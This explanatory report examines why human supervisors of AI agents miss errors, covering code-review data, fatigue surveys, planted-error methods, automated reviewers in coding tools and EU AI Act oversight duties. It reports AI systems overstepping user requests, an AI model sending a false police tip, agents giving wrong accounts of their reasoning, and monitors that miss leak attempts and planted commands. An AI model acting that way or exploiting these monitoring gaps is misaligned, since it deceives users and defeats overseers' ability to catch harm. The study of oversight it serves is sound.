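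Other developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. In a biology laboratory that was testing agents on its own research tasks, Passi and Singh saw how a flawed analysis can pass a test. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the accepted range. The scientists found the mistake only when they examined the agent's method.

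A third shortcut was to skim the output for anything odd, which can work well when the supervisor knows what to look for. A scientist in the same laboratory checked an agent's analysis with a simple plot of a fly's left and right legs. The legs of a walking fly alternate, so if the two lines don't, something is wrong. But the plot can't reveal every mistake. If an agent confuses a programming language that numbers the first video frame 0 with one that numbers it 1, every label shifts by one frame and the plot still looks plausible.

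Finally, developers trusted agents more when working in areas they didn't know. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." This person was paying attention but may have lacked the skill to recognise a subtle error. Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, though agreement is good evidence only if the two agents tend to make different mistakes.

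It is rarely practical for supervisors to read everything agents write. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. An agent's account of its reasoning may also be wrong. One of Dhanorkar's interviewees thought this happened about 10% of the time, and that the wrong accounts were worded as confidently as the rest.

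Samir Passi co-wrote both studies and the position paper by Mitchell and colleagues, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be. The laboratory's scientists were also deliberately looking for failures, so people who just want an answer from an agent would probably find fewer.

### Who reviews AI-written code?

Checking afterwards helps most when it happens soon. Fortune reported in October 2026 that in July an Anthropic model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and that it took two months for anyone to detect and report it. We can't tell from the delay who, if anyone, was watching.

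Software projects have a routine for checking work before it causes harm. A contributor proposes a change, others can comment on it, and someone with permission merges it into the shared code. In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) compared changes by people, by AI agents and by people working with AI in the same open-source projects. They counted someone as a newcomer to a project if it contained none of that person's code just before the project's first AI-assisted change.

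| Who made the change | Merged changes | Share with no human response except from the author | Average time until merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent alone | 4,751 | 2% | 2.4 days |
| Established contributor with AI | 4,953 | 61% | 1.0 day |
| Newcomer with AI | 13,618 | 87% | 0.2 days |
| Established contributor without AI | 54,261 | 15% | 2.3 days |
| Newcomer without AI | 80,396 | 23% | 3.7 days |

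(Established contributors here are those in the top half by the amount of code they had written.)

Overall, 79% of the merged changes that people made with AI had no comment or review from anyone else, compared with 20% of those made without it. Reviewers responded to nearly every change that an agent submitted alone, and rejected almost half. Perhaps they relaxed when a person's name was on the change because they assumed that person had already checked it. If the author was relying on the reviewers to check it, nobody may have read the code closely.

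The study can't confirm this. Someone may read a change carefully and merge it without commenting, and the author may have reviewed the AI's work before submitting it. Gao and colleagues also suspect that people used AI mostly for easy tasks, which need less discussion, but they did not compare the types of task.

A few prolific contributors could also account for much of the difference. About 1,800 people made the AI-assisted changes, while 24,000 made changes without AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined different projects, all related to AI research, and found that AI-assisted changes typically had a review rate 8.1 percentage points lower than other changes. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the changes by contributor. Comments per thousand lines fell for code both with and without signs of AI. Awan likewise found that reviews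 became more permissive even in projects where no agents were active.

Studies agree more on how quickly AI's changes are merged than on how often reviewers accept them. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from every agent it examined were merged faster on average than changes from people. According to the literature review in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), some studies find that reviewers accept AI's changes more often than human ones, while others find the opposite. The review also reports that code quality doesn't explain why reviewers merge some agents' changes without comment.

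Reviewers may still work harder on the AI code they discuss. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code. This is compatible with Gao's result, because changes that nobody comments on don't produce review conversations.

### Reading for longer, understanding less

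People give more attention to code when they believe an AI wrote it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short files. The researchers labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool, although people had written all the code. They switched the labels between participants to compare the same passage with and without one.

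Participants looked at labelled code for longer, spending about 15 extra seconds, or 60% more, on a passage of 25 lines. But their eyes moved in jumps of the same length as on unlabelled code, which the researchers interpret as equally thorough reading. That measure is fairly narrow, since a person who lingers on each line may well be thinking harder about it. The label also showed the instruction supposedly given to the AI, and 14 participants used it in their review, so some of the extra time may have gone into comparing the instruction with the code.

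Khojah's team planted faults in the files but did not measure whether participants found them, so it is unclear whether longer reading helped. An earlier laboratory study of 28 developers gives some reason for optimism. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that developers who knew code was machine-generated searched and verified more, and were better at repairing it.

Reading code still doesn't teach people as much about it as writing it does. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets included in the questions.

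The students with the agent finished faster and made fewer mistakes, but they understood their code less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider a large difference. All the students then had to add features using only the chatbot. Those who had used the agent did about as well as the others, but only because they started with better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, the agent users did worse.

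Students seemed to understand their code better when they accepted the agent's edits file by file. The seven who did so answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for the six who let edits through automatically. But these groups are tiny, and the seven had also scored higher on a programming quiz beforehand (71% against 60%). Even those seven understood their code less well than the average student with the chatbot.

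The students had little reason to study the code, because they didn't know that questions were coming and could see in a preview whether the game worked. For a practice project, that was a sensible way to save effort. But someone who works like this for months on a program that others depend on may not be able to judge whether an agent's next change is safe, even if they read it attentively.

### Tired supervisors

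Supervising AI can be tiring. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,488 US workers by Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which sells advice on adopting AI. It defines "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's capacity. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of workers who used AI said they had experienced it at some point. Workers who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk.

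Workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload, according to Fortune (2026). This fits the idea that watching uses up mental resources, but people in demanding jobs may supervise more AI and also be more tired for other reasons. Agents are also unlikely to be the only cause, since ITPro reported that "brain fry" affected 26% of marketing staff but 18% of software developers, even though software accounts for nearly half of the agent activity in Anthropic's data.

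BCG says brain fry can increase errors, but its survey was taken at a single point in time and can't establish that. The survey also didn't measure how many of an AI's mistakes tired people let through. Workers don't necessarily dislike the arrangement. In a separate survey by BCG (2026), 41% of regular AI users said AI had increased the mental load of their work, but two thirds reported higher job satisfaction.

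Another survey measured how long workers spend "botsitting", or making AI usable. Its sponsor, Glean, sells workplace AI, so it gains if employers decide that their current tools need too much help. Glean worked with researchers from three US universities and surveyed 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, Britain and Australia, according to Eberly's *The AI Cleanup Crew Is Getting Tired*. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* reports that workers spent an average of 6.4 hours a week botsitting and estimated that automation saved them 11 hours.

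People spent only 2.2 of the 6.4 hours supervising the AI's output. They spent another 2.3 hours giving the AI background information, and the rest on tasks such as fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. Based on Glean's percentages, people spent about 6.2 hours a week producing work with AI, which works out to about 21 minutes of supervision per hour of production. Whether that is enough depends on the work, because a legal contract could need far more checking than a routine email.

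HR Dive reports that nearly seven in ten AI users admitted to passing on AI-generated work that they had not reviewed, did not fully understand or could not defend. The figure combines all three, so it doesn't show how many people skipped the review. It would also include someone who read a whole technical report without fully understanding it.

### How many agents can one person review?

A simple calculation shows how quickly one person can run out of time to supervise agents. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, or four hours per workday. Suppose a developer spends that time instructing agents and reviewing their work, each agent completes six tasks a day, and each task takes five minutes to explain and 15 to review properly.

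| Agents | Tasks a day | Minutes left for review | Minutes available per task | Tasks she can review properly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 210 | 35 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 180 | 15 | 12 |
| 3 | 18 | 150 | 8 | 10 |
| 5 | 30 | 90 | 3 | 6 |
| 8 | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She can only just keep up with two agents. With five, she can properly review only as many tasks as she could with one, and the other 24 go unread unless she skims. With eight, giving instructions takes up all her time.

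Even two agents may be too many for a developer who rereads everything after each correction. If one task in three needs a second full review, two agents require five hours a day instead of four. The budget also leaves out the time she needs to remember what each agent was doing when she switches between them.

The number of missed errors grows faster than the amount of work. Suppose one task in ten contains a serious error and a proper review catches 80% of them. With two agents, about one error gets through every four days. With five agents and only six randomly chosen tasks reviewed each day, about 2.5 errors get through daily, roughly ten times as many for two and a half times the work.

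Choosing which tasks to review would help more than paying closer attention. If the six tasks she picked contained half of the day's errors, she would stop 1.2 errors instead of 0.5, and about 1.8 would still get through.

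## What keeps supervisors attentive for longer?

A supervisor who picks the right tasks to review still has to notice what is wrong with them. Airports have collected much of the data on how to help people spot problems, because they routinely plant fake weapons in the bags their staff inspect.

### Planted errors

Airport software called threat image projection adds a prerecorded X-ray of a gun, knife or bomb to the scans of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. When a screener presses the button to report a threat, the screen immediately shows whether it was fake. If it was, the screener examines the scan again without the fake threat.

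The method should make threats seem less rare, and it gives the employer a running estimate of each person's catch rate. In the earlier example, where one case in 100 contains an error, the supervisor's ideal catch rate is only 3%. Adding about four planted errors to every 100 real cases raises the share of cases with errors to 5% and the ideal catch rate to 19%. False alarms also rise, from about 0.2 to 5 per 1,000 harmless cases.

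In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for letters hidden among similar shapes. In an experiment with 32 students, adding 50 planted targets to 150 ordinary displays raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. They found more targets because they looked first at shapes resembling the letter most common among the planted targets. Eye tracking showed that they didn't examine more of each display.

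Planted errors help mainly with errors of the same kind. In another of these experiments, students searched for both T and O. When all the planted targets were the same letter, the students got no better at finding the other one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites an experiment in which water bottles appeared often, but this did not help people find the rare guns. An employer who plants misspelt names in an AI's reports shouldn't expect staff to notice more of its wrong conclusions.

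Chen and Howe also tested whether planted targets could replace the second reader in breast screening. Their volunteers searched for letters in one experiment and for simulated tumours in another, and the planted targets raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Compared with double reading, hits and false alarms both increased, with no convincing gain in sensitivity, the ability to tell images with a target from those without. Each experiment had only seven pairs of first readers. In the first experiment, people also took longer to declare an image clear, 22.8 seconds instead of 13.5.

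Results with professionals are somewhat better. Chen and Howe describe one study of baggage screeners and one of staff who check for cervical cancer. In both, bursts of frequent targets made people more willing to report a target and better at telling targets from harmless items. But the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images, so an employer would have to keep planting errors for supervisors to find.

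Most of the airport data concern how well planted images measure screeners' performance. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. Screeners who found more of them also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint, so the scores measure a useful skill. But the study had no comparison group without planted images, so it can't show whether the images make screeners better at finding real weapons.

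Scoring one person reliably takes a lot of planted errors. At this airport, about 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which means 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between people. That is too low for decisions about someone's job. A developer who answered 50 approval prompts a day, one of them planted, would need 20 working weeks to see 100 planted prompts.

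Scores can also become less informative over time. In *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) reports that reaching the same reliability took 92 images in the first half-year and 205 in the eighth. By then screeners found nearly all the planted threats, so their scores differed little. She recommends regularly replacing some of the images so that screeners don't just learn to recognise them.

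Some planted images also look fake. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found that about one in six did at a large European airport, for instance because a bomb lay at an odd angle to the laptop and belt beside it. Screeners spotted these misaligned threats more easily, but the effect on the scores was small. Without such images, the miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

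Researchers have started to use planted errors to test people who supervise AI. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that assesses teaching videos, experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the system's correct ratings, a sensitivity of about 1.1. They caught 55% of the planted errors that were four points off but only 29% of those two points off. The study used them only to test the experts, not to make them more careful.

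Planting errors in an AI agent's work is riskier than planting them in an X-ray image. If a developer misses a planted bug, it could end up in the product, so the software has to remove the bug automatically. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that supervisors who miss a planted error should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data for other purposes.

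Telling people after every ordinary case whether they were right may backfire. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis, found that rare targets made people more reluctant to report anything, and that this effect was larger in studies that gave feedback after each case. Presumably people learned from the feedback how rare the targets were.

### Breaks and rotation

European Union rules let screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. They then take a ten-minute break or move to another job at the checkpoint, such as searching bags by hand. Buser's team tested the rule with 71 professional screeners, who inspected images for an hour in a laboratory. Those who took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes detected no more threats than those who worked without a break, though they reported less distress.

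The team then let 22 screeners at an airport work for up to an hour at a time over four months. Sessions averaged about 35 minutes. The share of planted threats they found fell during a session only when they were inspecting many images per minute. These results may understate fatigue, because screeners could stop whenever they felt tired. Buser suggests airports could extend the limit to 30 or 40 minutes.

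Breaks helped much more in Bergum and Lehr's US Army experiments, reported in *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (1963). National Guard trainees watched a ring of lamps light up one after another and reported when a lamp failed to light. Those who rested for ten minutes after each half hour kept detecting failures at a nearly constant high rate over 90 minutes of watching, while those who worked without rest got worse.

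The difference probably comes from the task. Each lamp lit for a tenth of a second, so a trainee whose mind wandered missed the signal for good, whereas a screener has to decide on every image. An approval prompt also stays open until someone answers it. Breaks should therefore help someone who watches an agent's log live more than someone who answers prompts.

Rotating people who supervise AI agents takes more effort than rotating airport screeners. A screener can judge the next bag without knowing about the last one, but a supervisor who takes over an agent halfway through a task has to find out what it has done so far. Mitchell and colleagues propose moving people between tasks, or between versions of a task with and without AI, but do not test either.

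### Handing the task back

Another way to interrupt complacency is to have the supervisor do the machine's job for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in 1996 in a flight simulation much like the one from 1993, in which an automatic system handled the engine task. After about 40 minutes, some participants took over that task for ten minutes. After handing it back, they caught more of the system's failures than participants whose engine task had stayed automated throughout.

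Ten minutes of unaided work does little harm in a simulator. In a hospital, patients treated during that time would lose whatever benefit the AI brings, and an office worker would lose the time it saves.

Regular unaided work may not be enough to preserve skill either. The Polish doctors whose detection of growths fell after they began using AI were still doing many colonoscopies without it. If AI caused the decline, alternating between aided and unaided colonoscopies did not prevent it.

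### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

People who see the AI's answer first tend to look for reasons to agree with it. Asking supervisors to decide before they see it gives them their own opinion to compare it with.

In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos published an early test of three ways to present an AI's suggestions, with 199 people who had to cut the carbohydrates in various meals. Some decided first and then saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these groups over-relied on the AI less than people who saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others, so these designs may be least helpful to the people who need them most.

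In 2022, Fogliato and others tested deciding first with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional opinion before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. So deciding first can replace over-reliance with under-reliance. It is better suited to doctors who accept too many bad drafts than to recruiters who already overrule an AI that is more accurate than they are. The radiologists took no longer when they decided first, which suggests that this step can add little time when a decision takes only a moment.

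Forming an answer before seeing the AI's takes much more effort when the AI is an agent, because developers don't want to write a program just to judge the agent's version. A developer could instead note beforehand which files should change and what a test should show, then compare. Mitchell and colleagues propose an even easier method, which is to ask a question at risky moments, such as "what evidence would change your mind?" But a developer who answers it several times a day may soon do so without thinking.

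### Holding people accountable

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But staff who must meet a target for the number of tasks they complete have a reason to skim, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping such targets for people who oversee AI. They also recommend that nobody approve AI output if they benefit from its approval.

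Bergum and Lehr's experiments support the idea that being watched helps. Supervision by an officer was among the three most effective conditions they tested, but payment was not. The other two were rest periods and letting two people monitor together and talk about the signals. Pairs who could talk, but not about the signals, got worse over time just as people working alone did, so company by itself wasn't enough.

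A camera is a weaker form of supervision. In *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, Becker and colleagues tested whether filming people would stop them from missing rare targets. Filming improved detection overall, but people still missed rare targets more often than common ones. Cameras also didn't keep Google's volunteers awake, and Uber seldom looked at the footage from its cars.

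Accountability can make people defensive. Someone blamed for every missed error, but not for delays, has a reason to refuse harmless requests too. Passi and Singh describe a worse problem, in which users take the blame for agent failures they had no practical way to prevent. They want employers to assign oversight only to people with the time, training and authority to intervene.

### Warnings, training and clearer displays

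Warnings about automation bias have had mixed results. In Skitka's follow-up experiment, a warning reduced how often people followed wrong instructions but not how often they missed events. Responding to reminders can also become routine, as it did when drivers learned to nudge the steering wheel.

Seeing an automated system fail may keep supervisors more attentive than being warned that it can. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with a computer aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, but still not completely. The experiment was small, and people may become less careful again after months without a failure.

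Mitchell and colleagues propose training people to recognise when their attention is flagging and to know what kinds of error to expect. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gives some indirect support for the second kind of training. In that study, 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes faulty in ways that didn't show. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some misread the evidence when they had it. Telling such people to concentrate would not help much, because they were already checking and needed to know which test could prove the agent wrong.

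Better displays could supply some of that knowledge. Agents usually show a long list of their steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people using such a list missed small errors with large consequences. The researchers then designed a display that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

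Saving time helps supervisors, who often have too little of it, but the extra confidence is a risk because people who feel sure have less reason to check further. Passi and Singh also want displays to show less but more useful information, suited to the task and the user. However, the experiment suggests that selecting facts better won't by itself make people catch more errors.

### Letting software review first

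Makers of coding tools have begun to remove most approval prompts instead of trying to get people to read them. An automated reviewer, like the one Anthropic compared with its testers, checks the agent's riskier actions before they run and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond the user's request. The agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach.

In Claude Code, a person reviews only what is left after automatic checks. The agent stops and asks the user once three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, have been blocked, according to an article Anthropic had put online by April 2026 about how it built the feature. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no review.

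In that article's tests, a quick first check on its own wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real actions in which Claude had overstepped. Adding a slower second check cut the wrongly blocked share to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Anthropic uses both checks, accepting more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The reviewer also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 11% of the planted commands in Anthropic's August 2026 experiment.

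In most of the real oversteps missed by the reviewer, the reviewer saw the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Users know best what they agreed to, so a person's attention would be especially valuable for checking this.

In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, an undated article about the coding tool Cursor, Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and that only about 7% of chats are interrupted at all. They don't give the share of harmful actions that the reviewer misses, so the low interruption rate could mean that it allows too much.

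Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, ten of which overstep. At the rates in Anthropic's article, the software reviewer would block about eight of those ten, plus four harmless actions. If a human supervisor then decided on only those 12, two thirds of the actions she saw would be oversteps, compared with 1% if she had seen all 1,000. By the formula for the best criterion, a supervisor with a sensitivity of 1.7 should catch about 90% of the oversteps she sees instead of 3%. The 90% figure is optimistic, because harmless actions that software blocks by mistake probably look dangerous to people too. She also can't catch the two oversteps that the software missed, because she never sees them.

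Supervisors who get fewer prompts can give each one more attention, but they may lose track of the work. A developer who approves every step has a rough idea of what the agent is doing. One who gets her first prompt after an hour, when the agent has already changed 40 files, must decide whether deleting a database table makes sense in a plan she hasn't followed. If she has no time to catch up, she may approve it simply because everything has gone well so far.

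A supervisor may also become complacent about the reviewer, just as busy people in the 1993 flight simulations became complacent about machines that performed consistently. Yan's participants were no more careful when they received fewer prompts.

One possible compromise is what Mitchell and colleagues call batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows the user all the changes together. This would help the user follow the work without a prompt every few seconds, but the review comes too late to prevent irreversible actions.

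Neither company's article reports how well people judge the requests that still reach them. To find out, researchers could plant harmful requests among the blocked ones and compare developers who had followed the agent's work with developers who had not.

### How strong is the evidence?

The remedies below are ordered roughly by how strong the evidence is that they stop more errors. The automated reviewer comes first because it far outperformed Anthropic's testers, not because it makes people more attentive.

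| Remedy | Where researchers tested it | Result | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated first review | On real actions by agents that staff used at work, and on planted ones | Misses roughly 6% to 17% of harmful actions, depending on the test | Fairly strong for stopping errors, none for attention |
| Planted errors | In laboratories with students and professionals; with staff at work only as a measure | More hits, but only for similar errors and sometimes with more false alarms | Moderate |
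| Breaks | In laboratories and with airport staff at work | Large benefit for trainees watching lamps, none for screeners in a one-hour test | Mixed |
| Accountability for accuracy | Only in laboratories | Fewer automation-bias errors | Moderate to weak |
| Handing the task back | Only in laboratories | More failures caught afterwards | Moderate to weak |
| Deciding first | Only in experiments, including one with veterinary radiologists | Less over-reliance, but people also reject more correct advice | Moderate to weak |
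| Training that includes failures | Only in a laboratory, with 24 people | More checking, but still incomplete | Weak |
| Showing requirements and assumptions | Only in user studies | Faster checking, no meaningful gain in accuracy | Weak |
| Rotation between work with and without AI, practice without AI, training in scepticism and self-monitoring | Only proposed, by Mitchell and colleagues | – | None yet |
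| Questions at risky moments, batch review, overseers who don't benefit from approval | Only proposed, by Mitchell and colleagues | – | None yet |
| Guaranteed time, training and authority for overseers | Only proposed, by Passi and Singh | – | None yet |

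## Can a rule that a human must oversee the system work?

The European Union's AI Act will soon require organisations to give some supervisors the training and authority that Passi and Singh propose. These rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many AI-based medical devices and software that ranks job applicants. An ordinary chatbot or coding agent usually doesn't count as high-risk, and self-driving cars come under separate vehicle rules.

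### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 mainly binds providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. The design must let supervisors understand the system's limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, override it and stop it. It must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

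When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other biometric data, two competent people must also separately confirm the match before the organisation acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply where EU or national law considers it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum. Separate confirmation matters because pairs of students in Skitka's follow-up experiment followed as much wrong advice as students working alone. Even so, two people who each see the same convincing match may make the same mistake.

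According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use the system (deployers) must choose supervisors with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

As of December 2026, none of these duties applies. They were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies need were late, so *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for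 public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could therefore buy recruitment software in 2027 and use it for years without any of these duties.

A related duty already applies, but the same regulation weakened it. Organisations used to have to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Now they must take measures to support that understanding, and the law states that they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

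### Awareness and attention

A provider might meet the awareness requirement with an on-screen warning, though the warning in Skitka's experiment did not reduce missed events.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise the law for placing the awareness requirement on providers when many causes of automation bias arise in the workplace. For example, a software company can warn a recruiter about over-reliance, but her employer decides whether she gets fifteen seconds or five minutes per applicant. They want technical standards to draw on research into automation bias and to hold both the provider and the employer responsible.

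The behavioural scientist Michael Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, objects that the Act doesn't address whether supervisors will have the skills, attention or motivation for the job, or for how long. He is too harsh about skills, since Article 26 requires competence and training, but he is right about attention. A court might decide that "necessary support" includes breaks and a manageable workload, though the text doesn't mention either.

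Auditors could also check compliance without learning whether anyone pays attention. One method listed in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) is to confirm that a person can take control of the system at any time. The Uber operator in Tempe was able to take control, but she was watching television. Gaube and colleagues offer a more thorough template for documenting an oversight arrangement and judging whether it is coherent, effective and feasible. But an organisation could fill it in carefully and still not know what share of errors its supervisors catch.

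### Green's case against oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by University of Michigan professor Ben Green, surveys 41 policies. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some leave the final decision to staff, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, while the evidence suggests they can't. As a result, he argues, the policies do harm by making faulty algorithms seem legitimate.

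Suppose a benefits agency's staff get 4% of decisions wrong, and the agency wants to buy an algorithm that gets 8% wrong. When critics object, the agency promises that a caseworker will review every decision. If caseworkers catch 40% of the algorithm's errors and add none of their own, 4.8% of decisions will be wrong. The review reduces the algorithm's errors, but the agency has used the promise of review to justify a system that leaves the public worse off than before.

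Green's claim about ability is somewhat too broad, since Yan's participants stopped about 60% of an assistant's unrequested actions and supervisors do better in some conditions than others. But Green's argument needs only the weaker claim that agencies rely on supervisors without knowing how many errors they catch, which is true of most of the workplaces in the studies so far. Green also told the Financial Times that people who review automated decisions to ban Gmail accounts have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

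He proposes that institutions prove that oversight works before they rely on it. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that the human supervisors can do what it expects of them. The public would then review that case before the agency could adopt the system, and the agency would keep monitoring the system afterwards.

One objection is that this requirement holds algorithms to a higher standard than staff, whose own errors the agency may never have measured. A strict version could also block useful systems. In the Swedish screening trial, readers found more cancers with AI, but the trial didn't measure how many of the AI's misses they caught. Accepting that kind of trial as proof too would be sensible, since it compares people and AI working together with the system they would replace.

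### Who gets the blame

Green also worries that oversight policies let agencies and software companies shift blame onto frontline staff. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had little control over it, which protects the system's reputation.

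Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level in a crucial tank, and the indirect reading was wrong, so the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error, although managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the part of the plant where the accident began.

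The operators did make the accident worse, so the headlines were incomplete rather than false. But blaming only the operators leaves the same misleading gauge in place for the next ones.

The AI Act puts its duties on companies, which should help. But an employer that has trained a supervisor and given her a stop button may still find it easy to blame her personally for a missed error. This would be harder if the employer had measured catch rates. If it knew that staff caught only 30% of errors at their current workload, it should have expected misses.

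### Other reasons to involve a person

Supervisors do more than catch errors. People who lose a benefit or a job because of an AI's decision may want someone to hear their side, and a supervisor can consider facts the system never had.

Appeals also make errors easier to catch, because the people affected pick out the doubtful cases. Suppose 100 of 10,000 decisions are wrong, and 30 of the people wronged appeal, along with 99 of the other 9,900 people. Almost a quarter of the appeals are then justified. By the formula for the best criterion, a reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.7 who considers both kinds of mistake equally bad should catch about 56% of the errors among the appeals, or 17. If she reviewed all 10,000 decisions instead, she should catch only about three. However, the 70 people who were wronged but didn't appeal get no review, and they may be the least able to defend themselves.

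Appeals and reviews only work if the reviewer actually examines the case. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, and regulators don't accept a token review as a way around it. According to the World Economic Forum article, the reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision and enough knowledge to weigh all the relevant data. Someone who signs 200 refusals an hour without reading them falsely reassures applicants that a person considered their case.

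Another reason for human oversight is that blame becomes hard to assign if people give up control entirely, as *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) argues. This seems right, but it doesn't follow that the last person to click "approve" should be responsible.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) suggest a better approach for AI agents. Their example is a research leader whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. Checking each reply would defeat the purpose of the agent, and reviewing overall patterns could come too late to prevent harm. They want her to set rules in advance, including when the agent must stop and ask, then inspect its work and improve the rules. If the agent leaks unpublished research, she owes an explanation even if she did nothing wrong, because she had the chance to take precautions. That makes sense for someone who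 understands the agent and chose its rules, but an office worker who merely accepted the default settings could be blamed for failures they had little control over.

A final reply to Green is that an imperfect check may still be worth having, because a supervisor who stops 30% of serious errors prevents harm. But the benefit has to outweigh the time the check takes and the needless overrides it leads to. The check can also make decisions worse, as it did when Dell'Acqua's recruiters overrode the better AI. Other people may also take less care because they know someone is checking.

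### Four policies compared

If supervisors catch too few errors, an organisation can support them better, reserve them for rare high-stakes decisions, replace them with automated checks, or stop using the system. Suppose an AI proposes 10,000 benefit decisions a month and gets 100 wrong, 20 of them seriously. Staff review every decision and catch 30% of the errors. The invented figures below show how much each policy's results depend on its assumptions.

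| Policy | Assumption | Errors that get through | Serious errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Staff catch 30% | 70 | 14 |
| Support staff better | Staff catch 50% | 50 | 10 |
| Staff review only the 1,000 cases with most at stake | These contain all the serious errors and no others, and staff catch 80% | 84 | 4 |
| An automated check replaces staff | It catches 85% of all errors | 15 | 3 |
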